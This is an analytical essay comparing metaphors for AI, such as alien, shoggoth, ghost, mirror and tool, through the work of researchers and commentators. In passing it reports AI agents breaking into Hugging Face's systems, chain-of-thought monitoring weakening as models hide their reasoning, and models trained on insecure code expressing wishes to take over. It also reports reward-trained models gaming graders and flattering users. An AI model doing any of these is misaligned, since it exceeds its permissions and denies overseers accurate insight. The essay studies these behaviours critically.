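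A member of the team at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* that colleagues there say "I asked shoggoth" instead of naming the model. They do this to remind themselves that they are dealing with alien entities they neither understand nor trust, whereas "I asked Claude" makes them think of something like a person. They are using a metaphor to counter anthropomorphic language, although "I asked shoggoth" still treats the model as someone who can answer.

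### Harari, Hinton, Yudkowsky and Soares

The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *The Economist* in April 2023 that "we have just encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth". In his book *Nexus* (2024) he suggests that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence". He uses "alien" to mean that AI depends less on human designs as it develops, and that it makes decisions and produces ideas in ways that are foreign to people.

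One of his examples is AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought the program's move 37 was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. The example shows that a machine can find good ideas that people have missed, though people can still learn from them, as professional players did when they studied AlphaGo's games and changed how they play.

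Harari worries most about language, because laws, religions and money all depend on stories that people tell one another, and a machine that tells stories could influence all of them. Although he describes AI as alien, he proposes familiar kinds of regulation. In the *Economist* essay he compared AI to medicines, which companies must test before selling, and said his first rule would be that an AI must disclose that it is an AI.

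Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told *MIT Technology Review* that it was sometimes as if aliens had landed and people had not realised "because they speak very good English". He estimated that the largest language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He took this as a sign that the machines might have a better way of learning. He also pointed out that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and pass it to all the others at once, whereas a person who learns quantum mechanics can't transfer that knowledge directly to anyone else.

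In the same interview, though, Hinton defended the models' tendency to make things up by pointing out that people do it constantly. Human memory reconstructs the past and often gets it wrong, and he thought the models were doing the same kind of thing. So Hinton thinks AI is alien in how it learns and how much knowledge it can hold, but that it thinks like people in at least some ways.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider AI alien because of its goals. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares training to natural selection. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it gave them a liking for sweetness and fat, which people now satisfy with ice cream and with sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had rewarded would have had trouble predicting sucralose.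 Similarly, they argue, rewarding an AI for helpful behaviour would give it some tangle of preferences that led to helpful behaviour during training. A much more capable AI could satisfy those preferences in ways that have nothing to do with people, and would use the planet's resources to do it. They conclude that governments must stop the development of such systems everywhere, by treaty and if necessary by force.

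The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts much of the premise but rejects the conclusion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that an AI with alien motivations "can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter". Its motives need not match human ones in every imaginable situation, as long as it behaves well in the situations it actually meets. The dispute is then about which situations matter. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the moment when an AI first becomes able to take control, which nobody can fully rehearse and which may allow no second attempt. I think the sucralose comparison is therefore less decisive than it first seems. It shows that training can produce strange tastes, but not that those tastes will decide what an AI does at that moment.

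### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

The most prominent person inside an AI company to use the image is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki (2026) argued that no laboratory is ready for what it is building. He began with a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw early results from a project on models that reason in written steps, and stayed at the office trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. He now expects that progress could continue at the same speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors.

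Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" because it results from repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, though other researchers dispute the phrase. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside an AI, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but they cannot fully describe how the whole system works. Since this process is so different from the one that produced human intelligence, Pachocki writes, nobody can assume that AI follows human principles by default, or that an AI which has learned those principles will extend them to new cases as a person would.

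Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run and is hard because it requires generalization. As AI systems improve, people use them in situations increasingly unlike those in training, including dealings with other AI systems. They also need to behave well whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

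Pachocki describes two ways to train for this, each with a weakness. Developers can reward good behaviour directly, usually by having another AI judge it against written principles. This works well in ordinary cases but depends on what the training covered. He gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, keeping to a rule against manipulating people but ignoring the spirit of their other training. Developers can instead draw on the decent characters in the human writing a model was trained on. But if further training pushes the model hard towards difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

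Because neither method is reliable, developers need a way to check the result. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company rewards the answer but does not grade the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI also hid the reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, partly to avoid pressure to make it look good. But Pachocki reports that this check is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

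He therefore hopes that companies will often slow down voluntarily until they share safety bars, which are standards a developer must meet before going further. He wants governments to make these bars compulsory, with outside auditors, public agencies or international bodies to enforce them, and to make international coordination on AI development a top priority. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he does not ask for an indefinite worldwide halt, but he thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer".

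OpenAI was itself moving quickly. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that the company had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its research staff got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the essay's argument circular, because Pachocki says the best reason to keep training smarter models is to defend against the dangers of other AI. The tension is real, but it also explains why Pachocki wants coordination. A company that slows down alone may face attackers with better models than its own, but if everyone slows down, there is less to defend against.

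Outside the title, Pachocki uses the word "alien" only once, near the end, where he hopes that people will not be left behind by "an alien intellect exceeding our own". His argument would be the same without it. He says that developers produce these systems by a process they don't fully understand, cannot be sure how the systems will behave in new situations, and are losing their best means of finding out. Someone could make that case about a new drug or an experimental reactor, and the usual answer there is also to go slowly and let outsiders inspect the evidence. The word "alien" adds the suggestion of a mind with its own purposes. Pachocki does believe that some AI agents will pursue their own objectives, but he argues for that separately.

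The title influenced how people reported the essay. Kahn reports Pachocki as arguing that AI is "best understood as something akin to an alien lifeform", but the essay never says this. In China, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026) translated "alien mind" as 异星心智, literally "a mind from another planet". Its headline announced that OpenAI had already created one and that all humanity must brake. The article translated Pachocki's heading "Intellect we don't fully understand" accurately, but its opening lines described a mind that humans could not possibly understand in full. *An Alien Mind* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, kept closer to the text. His list of 16 key points never uses the word "alien", though one of them is that AI will not remain a tool.

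### The mirror

The main objection to the alien image is that AI learns almost entirely from data that people produced. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that today's AI systems are mirrors made from this data. A chatbot's output can look like thought without there being a second thinker, just as a reflection can look exactly like a face without being a second face. On this view, a hiring program that favors men learned to do so from employers' past decisions, and calling the program alien would excuse those employers. Vallor also thinks these systems can do harm, because their data record the past, and a society that relies on them to make its decisions is likely to repeat it.

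The shoggoth metaphor began as Tetraspace's reply to a post about a truth about GPT-3 that humans supposedly could not accept. According to Goujon and Ricci, that truth was that "GPT-3 is a mirror". They read the tentacled body as a reflection of humanity, drawn from everything people have put online, and the mask as a comfort for those who would rather not see it.

Some evidence from inside the industry supports Vallor, at least on how AI assistants behave. Anthropic says in its *persona selection model* that human-like behaviour seems to be the default result of training, and that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. To explain this, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters from human writing, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They conclude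 that developers should reason about the Assistant somewhat as they would about a person, and should add stories of admirable AIs to the training text. People who call AI a "shoggoth" to avoid thinking of it as a person would presumably advise the opposite.

Pachocki mentions the persona selection model in his essay and implies in reply that an AI can "simulate facets of human behavior" through a process that is nothing like a human life. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an actress who studies drunk people until she can play any of them, but does not become drunk. Marks and colleagues leave room for this possibility in *The persona selection model*, which describes views ranging from the masked shoggoth, an outer agent that uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends, to the opposite view.

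Strange errors are weaker evidence for the alien metaphor than they might seem. In early 2023 researchers found that certain strings, such as the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp, made OpenAI's models behave bizarrely. Asked to repeat that name, one model answered "distribute", a mistake no person would make. The string had its own entry in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model had learned almost nothing about it. The failure that worries Pachocki most, in which a model bends good principles until they allow what it is trying to do, is familiar in people, which counts against the alien metaphor.

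Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi, a statistician, offer a way to accept both images. They agree that a language model is a shoggoth, but say that people have long lived among shoggoths, since markets and bureaucracies also condense what huge numbers of people know and want into something simpler. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi adds, borrowing from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that such a model is more like a library catalogue than an individual mind. A market consists entirely of human choices, yet it can ruin a town without anyone intending it, and nobody can predict it by asking what a decent person would do in its place. Something can therefore come wholly from people and still not behave like a person, which answers Vallor's objection. The catalogue comparison is harder to apply to AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

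## AI as a ghost

In folklore, a ghost is what remains of a person after death. It may speak in the person's voice and remember the person's life, but it has no body and no need to eat or stay alive. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, began using the word for language models in October 2025. The word suits something that comes from people without being a person. The metaphor came out of a technical argument about the best way to build intelligent machines, whereas the shoggoth spread as a joke among people uneasy about chatbots.

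### The squirrel and the zebra

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, took the other side of that argument. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that general methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers who build language models revere the essay and assume that it supports their work, since their models do improve with more computing power. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton disagreed. He said that language models learn from text written by people, which is finite and full of human bias. He pointed to AlphaZero, which learned Go without any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. He wants a machine that keeps learning from its own experience, as animals do, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of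 the way there.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, conceded that people write the training text, pick the examples and tune the rewards, so nobody has an algorithm that simply learns from the world. But he doubted that such an algorithm exists. AlphaZero is weak evidence for it because Go is a small, closed world, which he compared to a harder version of tic-tac-toe. Animals are also weak evidence, he argued, because they don't start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of being born, which it could not do if it had to begin as an untrained program does, by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward. Evolution had already developed most of this ability and stored it in DNA, and much of what people call learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

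A neural network needs a starting point too. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train the network to predict text from the internet (pretraining), which gives it enough structure to learn from rewards. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Because imitation and evolution are such different processes, he expects different results from them, and he concludes that today's researchers are "summoning ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from humanity's documents, rather than building animals. Musk had spoken of summoning a demon, but Karpathy's ghost does not exist until developers make it, and he mentions Casper, the friendly cartoon ghost, to show that ghosts need not be frightening. He thought more training might make ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay different for good. In that case ghosts could be to animals as planes are to birds, and the difference would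 not make them failures.

Karpathy was a guest on the same podcast later that month. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected to comparing pretraining with evolution. He argued that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution must therefore pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy accepted some of this but replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general machinery for spotting patterns and solving problems. He would like to keep the machinery and remove many of the facts, because he thinks models rely on them too heavily and struggle when a task is unlike anything on the internet.

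Patel's objection weakens Karpathy's description of pretraining as "crappy evolution" more than it weakens the ghost metaphor. If pretraining is even less like evolution than Karpathy supposed, there is even less reason to expect it to produce something like an animal.

In the interview, Karpathy also calls what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection" of the internet, which fits the image of a ghost well. Patel had calculated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 model, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), stores about 0.07 bits per token of training data. For text in the current conversation, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. So a model asked about a chapter of a book tends to give a roughly correct account from memory, and a much better one if the user pastes in the chapter.

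### Training by reward

In *The space of minds*, a post from November 2025, Karpathy compares the selection pressures on animals and language models. Natural selection gave animals a drive to stay alive, instincts for power, status and reproduction, and many abilities for reading one another. Training selects a language model for imitating human text and then for solving problems, and companies choose between versions partly by testing which one keeps more people using the product. He calls this "commercial evolution". He also calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, a phrase from stories about aliens, but he wanted a separate word for them because they are made from human material, which muddles the contact.

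The post offers an explanation for why a model can excel at one task and fail badly at a similar one. Evolution favours all-round competence because an animal that fails at almost anything important dies, whereas a model faces no such penalty for failing to count the r's in "strawberry". Researchers had noticed this unevenness well before the ghost metaphor appeared. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* dates the term "jagged frontier" to 2023, when Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school popularised it after a study of management consultants.

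Karpathy gave a newer example in an April 2026 talk to company founders, recorded in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). A leading model could find unknown security holes in software, yet might answer "walk" when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. Karpathy explained the models' strengths by whether a computer can check the answers and whether a laboratory cares enough about the task to train for it. The models' chess improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for instance, which he attributed to someone at OpenAI adding many chess games to the training text.

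That explanation has little to do with the ghost metaphor. A system that never saw a human document would also be jagged. AlphaZero, for example, played board games better than any person and did nothing else. Today's models are jagged mainly because developers train them heavily on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

Training by reward is also the biggest problem for the ghost image, because a system that discovers its own methods does more than echo the people who wrote its training text. In October 2025 Karpathy described a model as a distillation of human documents "with some sprinkle on top". But in December he wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) that the stages after pretraining, which used to be short, now included long runs of reward training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. These runs used computing power originally meant for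 pretraining, and he credited them with most of the year's progress. They also taught models to split a problem into steps and to go back when a step failed. Developers could hardly have taught this by example, because nobody knew what the best written reasoning for a model would look like.

Karpathy kept the image anyway, and he has a reasonable case. Most of the information in a model still comes from human text, and training with rewards achieves little without it. He learned this at OpenAI, where he worked on a program meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and succeeded too rarely to learn anything. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model.

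It is less clear whether rewards will make the ghosts more like animals. Karpathy told Patel that this could happen over time and that researchers should aim for it. People do train dogs with rewards. But in the same interview he doubted that humans use reinforcement learning much for thinking, as opposed to physical skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. He admires animals for their curiosity, play and continual learning, and drilling a model on mathematics problems does not obviously produce any of these. The November post lists reward training among the pressures that set models apart from animals. This kind of training seems likely to make a model less like a ghost but not much more like an animal.

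### Whose ghost?

A ghost is normally the ghost of one person, whereas a language model draws on the writing of millions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers an account of who, if anyone, is speaking. A developer can turn a text predictor into a chatbot by placing a hidden passage before the user's words that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample conversation. The model continues the text in the same style, in effect playing the assistant. It is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part, because anything the user types can change the role.

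Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain how they think of a chatbot's character. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one. In their view, the chatbot's character is similarly unsettled, a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

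Shanahan and colleagues separate the characters a chatbot plays from the simulator, the machinery that produces them. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, not even pretended ones. When users goad a chatbot into making threats, the model is playing another character, one it can play because its training text includes people who make threats. The threats don't reveal a real self, since in this account a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase "the ghost in the machine" to mock the idea of a separate mind operating the body, and Shanahan and colleagues reject that kind of ghost too. Karpathy uses "ghost" for the whole machine, not for a mind hidden inside it.

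Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before any reward training. Anthropic's persona selection model extends the idea to finished products, in which the main character is the Assistant. Some of the best evidence for it comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues argue that training shifts the model towards whatever sort of character would have written that code, and someone who quietly sabotages a customer's software is probably malicious in other ways. Consistent with this explanation, models did not turn malicious when the training requests openly asked for insecure code, since writing it was then no longer a sign of bad character.

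Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on pretraining, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported, but his metaphor and his new colleagues' theory lead to different advice. He chose "ghost" to stop people from relying on intuitions about living creatures. Marks and colleagues recommend using intuitions about people, so long as they apply to the Assistant and not to the network that plays it. The two views are mostly compatible, since his concerns how the system came about and theirs concerns the character it presents. They do seem to disagree about yelling at a model, which Karpathy told the founders makes it work neither better nor worse. On the persona account it might well matter, because the people in the training text react to being yelled at. Marks and colleagues cite a report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing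 Pokémon and reasoned worse when it did. That is only a correlation, as a desperate position in the game could cause both, but an experiment could settle the question.

Both accounts suggest that a model's apparent motives may come from the text it was trained on. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to name paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. The goal came from stories about AI, in which paperclips often appear. Similarly, the Bing chatbot could have talked about wanting to be free without having any wish for freedom.

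Motives that a model copies from human writing can still do damage. Shanahan and colleagues admit that once a chatbot can send email, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so starts to seem unimportant. Reward training may also add motives that didn't come from human writing. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists an urge to guess what a task's grader is looking for and a craving for the average user's approval, which leads to flattery. His use of "urge" and "craving" in a post that warns readers against thinking of models as animals shows how hard the habit is to break.

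### The living writers

The ghost metaphor at least reminds readers that a model's abilities come from people. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post on Shalizi's blog Three-Toed Sloth, presents a paper in *Science* that makes the same point without the metaphor. The paper, whose four authors include Farrell and Gopnik, describes large models as a cultural technology like writing or print, which lets people use information that other people have accumulated. This description raises the question of what those other people should get in return.

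In his posts about ghosts, Karpathy describes the training text as "humanity's documents", which credits no writer in particular. Many of those writers are alive, and some are suing AI companies, though the word "ghost" suggests they are dead and no longer care. Karpathy also wants to strip out facts and keep only the problem-solving ability. That ability came from their writing too, but removing the facts would make any one writer's contribution even harder to trace.

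No bill, regulation or major policy proposal seems to have used the ghost metaphor by late 2026. It is only a year old, and Karpathy has presented it mostly to programmers, researchers and investors. He also told the founders in April that he did not know whether it had "direct practical power". A more basic reason may be that the metaphor suggests no obvious remedy. Lawmakers can picture caging a monster or recalling a faulty tool, but the usual responses to a ghost are to exorcise it or find out what it wants, and neither offers a model for a law. Writers who want payment already have copyright law, with its settled terms for copying and licensing, so they may not need the metaphor.

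Karpathy advises people to be suspicious of a model and find out by trial what it can do, and a regulator could turn this advice into a rule. Medical licensing works because a doctor who has passed difficult exams can usually be trusted with easier tasks. The same can't be assumed of a system that finds obscure security holes but gives bad advice about a car wash, so a regulator might require a separate test for each use, however well the system had done elsewhere. But the argument for such a rule rests on uneven test results, and a regulator could make it without the ghost metaphor.

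## AI as a tool

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that people should think of the company's GPT-4 model "as a tool, not a creature". He was answering a question about jobs from the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have meant the threat to employment. But Altman had written the statement in a 2015 blog post about human extinction.

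Altman at first replied only about jobs, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the Senate hearing. He said that people have "a great deal of control over" GPT-4 and that it is good at tasks rather than jobs, though he also expected it to automate some jobs entirely. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

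Afterwards a reporter asked how soon AI might become "self-aware" if Congress did nothing. According to Fox News, Altman said that people should keep talking about AI as a tool "because it's so tempting to anthropomorphize it", and called the alternative "the wrong frame". He also gave two examples of "scary AI", one that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computer systems, and either could be dangerous without being a creature.

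Altman had used the same phrase the night before, at a dinner with more than 60 members of the House of Representatives. Ro Khanna, the Democrat whose district includes Silicon Valley, told CNN that Altman's most helpful contribution was "ramping down the hype". Altman was asking Congress for regulation, and a frightened Congress would have been more likely to provide it, which weakens the cynical reading that he was calming lawmakers to avoid regulation.

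At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI called GPT-4 a tool and suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM also told the senators that AI is "just a tool", but she argued that because tools serve different purposes, Congress should regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself. The metaphor is compatible with both policies, since governments license the makers of some tools, such as explosives for mining, but not of others, such as hammers.

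The tool image also left open who should be held responsible for a mistake. Altman said that companies like his bear "a lot of responsibility" for the tools they release, but that users do too. Senator Amy Klobuchar told him that her staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and to say where voters should go instead. ChatGPT's draft sent them to 1234 Elm Street, an address it had made up. Altman replied that a user of such a tool can check the text, change it or ask for another version. When a hammer causes an accident, it is usually easy to tell whether the carpenter was careless or the hammer was defective. In Klobuchar's example, ChatGPT made the error in response to an ordinary request, but the tweet would do harm only if somebody posted it without checking it.

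People use the word "tool" for AI as a description and as a demand. As a description, it means that people act and that AI is one of the things they act with. As a demand, it means that developers must keep AI that way. Altman's advice to "keep talking" about AI as a tool could mean either. Someone who is sure of the description has little reason to make the demand, because ordinary tools cannot make plans and no law is needed to stop them.

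### The tool as a description

Bender's objection to describing AI as a creature starts with the name of the field, which she says was a marketing term from the beginning. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a grant proposal he wrote with three colleagues in 1955. They needed one label for a mixture of topics, including programming languages and artificial neurons, and they wanted to keep their distance from Wiener's cybernetics. The label now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, transcribe speech, match photographs of the same person or supposedly pick out criminals by their faces. Bender argues that the shared name makes these separate systems, which people built for separate purposes, look like one flexible learner. A legislator who agreed with her would write separate rules for face-reading software and translation software rather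 than a rule for "AI" as a whole.

The claim that all AI systems are purpose-built no longer fits the ones people argue about most. A single language model can translate a letter, write a program and play chess. The marketing of AI also continues: in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", and that whoever wins it wins. Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) argues that such terms distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect their worries, and finds the same broken metaphors in both the panic and the hype about AI.

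Bender also helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrot". Although a parrot is an animal rather than a tool, Bender, Gebru and colleagues chose the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) to deny that a model is a speaker. When two people talk, each tries to work out what the other means. They argue that a model means nothing by its sentences, and that readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to finding a person behind the words.

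"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives an example of how fluent output can mislead. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into the Hebrew for "attack them". Because the translation was fluent, people who couldn't read the original had no sign of a mistake. The paper also considers whose language the models repeat. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men.

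Bender and colleagues advise developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs first, choose and document their data instead of taking in everything on the web, consider before they start whether the planned system serves people's values, and look for research directions other than ever larger models. These recommendations cover how to make a product but set no limit on its capabilities.

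The parrot metaphor has become a poor description of what models can do, since a system that only recombined its training text would not be expected to solve an open problem like Navier–Stokes. A correct proof doesn't show whether a model means anything by its sentences, and fluent mistakes can mislead people whether or not it does.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) accept the parrot metaphor's implication that nobody is speaking, but not its suggestion that the machine is therefore trivial. They compare language models with print and, as Farrell and Shalizi had already done, with markets and bureaucracies. Such a model can summarise text and also rearrange what it has condensed. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants,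 and with the workers who rated the model's answers. People talk about markets and states as if they were persons, and Farrell and colleagues think people are prone to make the same mistake with chatbots. They place chatbots in a line of fictional characters that includes Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

Farrell and colleagues compare language models to markets, which no one person can wield like a hammer. Their example of the harm such a system can do is the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks had watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Farrell and colleagues expect language models to raise similar problems. Models are most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare, which may make culture more uniform. A few companies own the models, which may let them profit at the expense of the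 people who wrote the text. Farrell and colleagues base their remedy on history. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and markets acquired deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because people campaigned for these safeguards and kept revising them.

The weak point in Farrell and colleagues' argument is the claim that large models are fundamentally different from agents and that making them bigger will not change this. They say that people and other animals act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and think up new goals. They thought AI was still very far from doing so, though they saw no reason in principle why it never could. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a "category error" to see language models as "self-motivated agents in the making".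 By then companies were selling systems that operate computers and carry out long tasks, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face plainly acted on the world, though it is harder to say whether they had goals of their own.

### Normal technology

The most influential version of this description in policy debate comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They object to both hopeful and fearful visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They present their phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. Their claim that AI is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" combines description and prescription.

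Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve, and that people will have time to adapt. Their prediction depends on separating three steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then decide to adopt those products and change how they work. Each step has its own limits on speed. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, because the large gains came only when owners rebuilt the factory floor around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

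Their policy follows from this. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put most of the defence in email filters and in the accounts the fraudster is trying to reach. They call the general aim resilience, meaning that society can absorb a shock and recover. They also warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because such measures would concentrate power in a few hands.

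Many readers took "normal" to mean dull, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had to explain that it means neither mundane nor predictable. Others understood the word but rejected it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's own author, would like it to be true, and argues that it plays down how much superintelligent AI could change. From the opposite side, the education writer Audrey Watters criticized the word in a talk to a university series on AI in education (Watters, 2026, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*). Unlike "gradual", "normal" hints that people should get used to the technology. A school could accept the claims about slow adoption and still decide that it doesn't want a chatbot in the classroom.

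By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology", expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. When they tested this, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The three researchers disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. In medicine, for example, they think AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would then cause delays. Defenders of the status quo tend to stop at this observation, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask how trials could become faster.

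In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI required no "drastic policy interventions". According to the new essay, adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change". The two claims are compatible because the changes they want are to hospitals, regulators and professions. If people and institutions decide what AI does to the world, they are the natural target for the law. Someone who accepts this description of AI will usually come to support rules about uses and products, as Montgomery did.

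### The tool as a demand

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made "tool AI" a familiar term in 2012 when he criticised the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His second objection, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

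As Karnofsky defined them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, which the driver may take or reject in favour of another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick the driver, since it isn't trying to get the driver to do anything. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so people should picture very capable AI as a tool by default. He thought such a tool might even help people work out how to make agents safe.

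*Tools versus agents*, a forum post about Holden Karnofsky's definition of tool AI, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, to kill everybody or to cure every disease. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would list both and a person would choose the second. Real plans are harder to judge. Drivers know what they want from a route and can see all of it on a map, but a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals would have millions of consequences, and any readable summary would leave out nearly all of them. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the summary might omit the one drawback people would care about, or make the plan look as attractive as possible. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* classed the proposal as a kind of oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

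In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen objects that AI tools will not remain tools. His first argument is economic. When one step of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining step limits the overall speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed, and a competitor who removes the supervisor will win. The human may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play alongside programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, by his account, games were increasingly decided by the humans' own errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. He also argues that customers want the result rather than advice. With Google Maps, he writes, "we want to be at our destination without doing any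 driving".

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to look at next learns more from the same effort, just as a medical trial can need fewer patients if it can stop early or move patients to the treatment that seems to be working. He adds that an agent can always do whatever a tool does by only giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. One of his epigraphs is Wiener's remark about slaves who are both intelligent and obedient.

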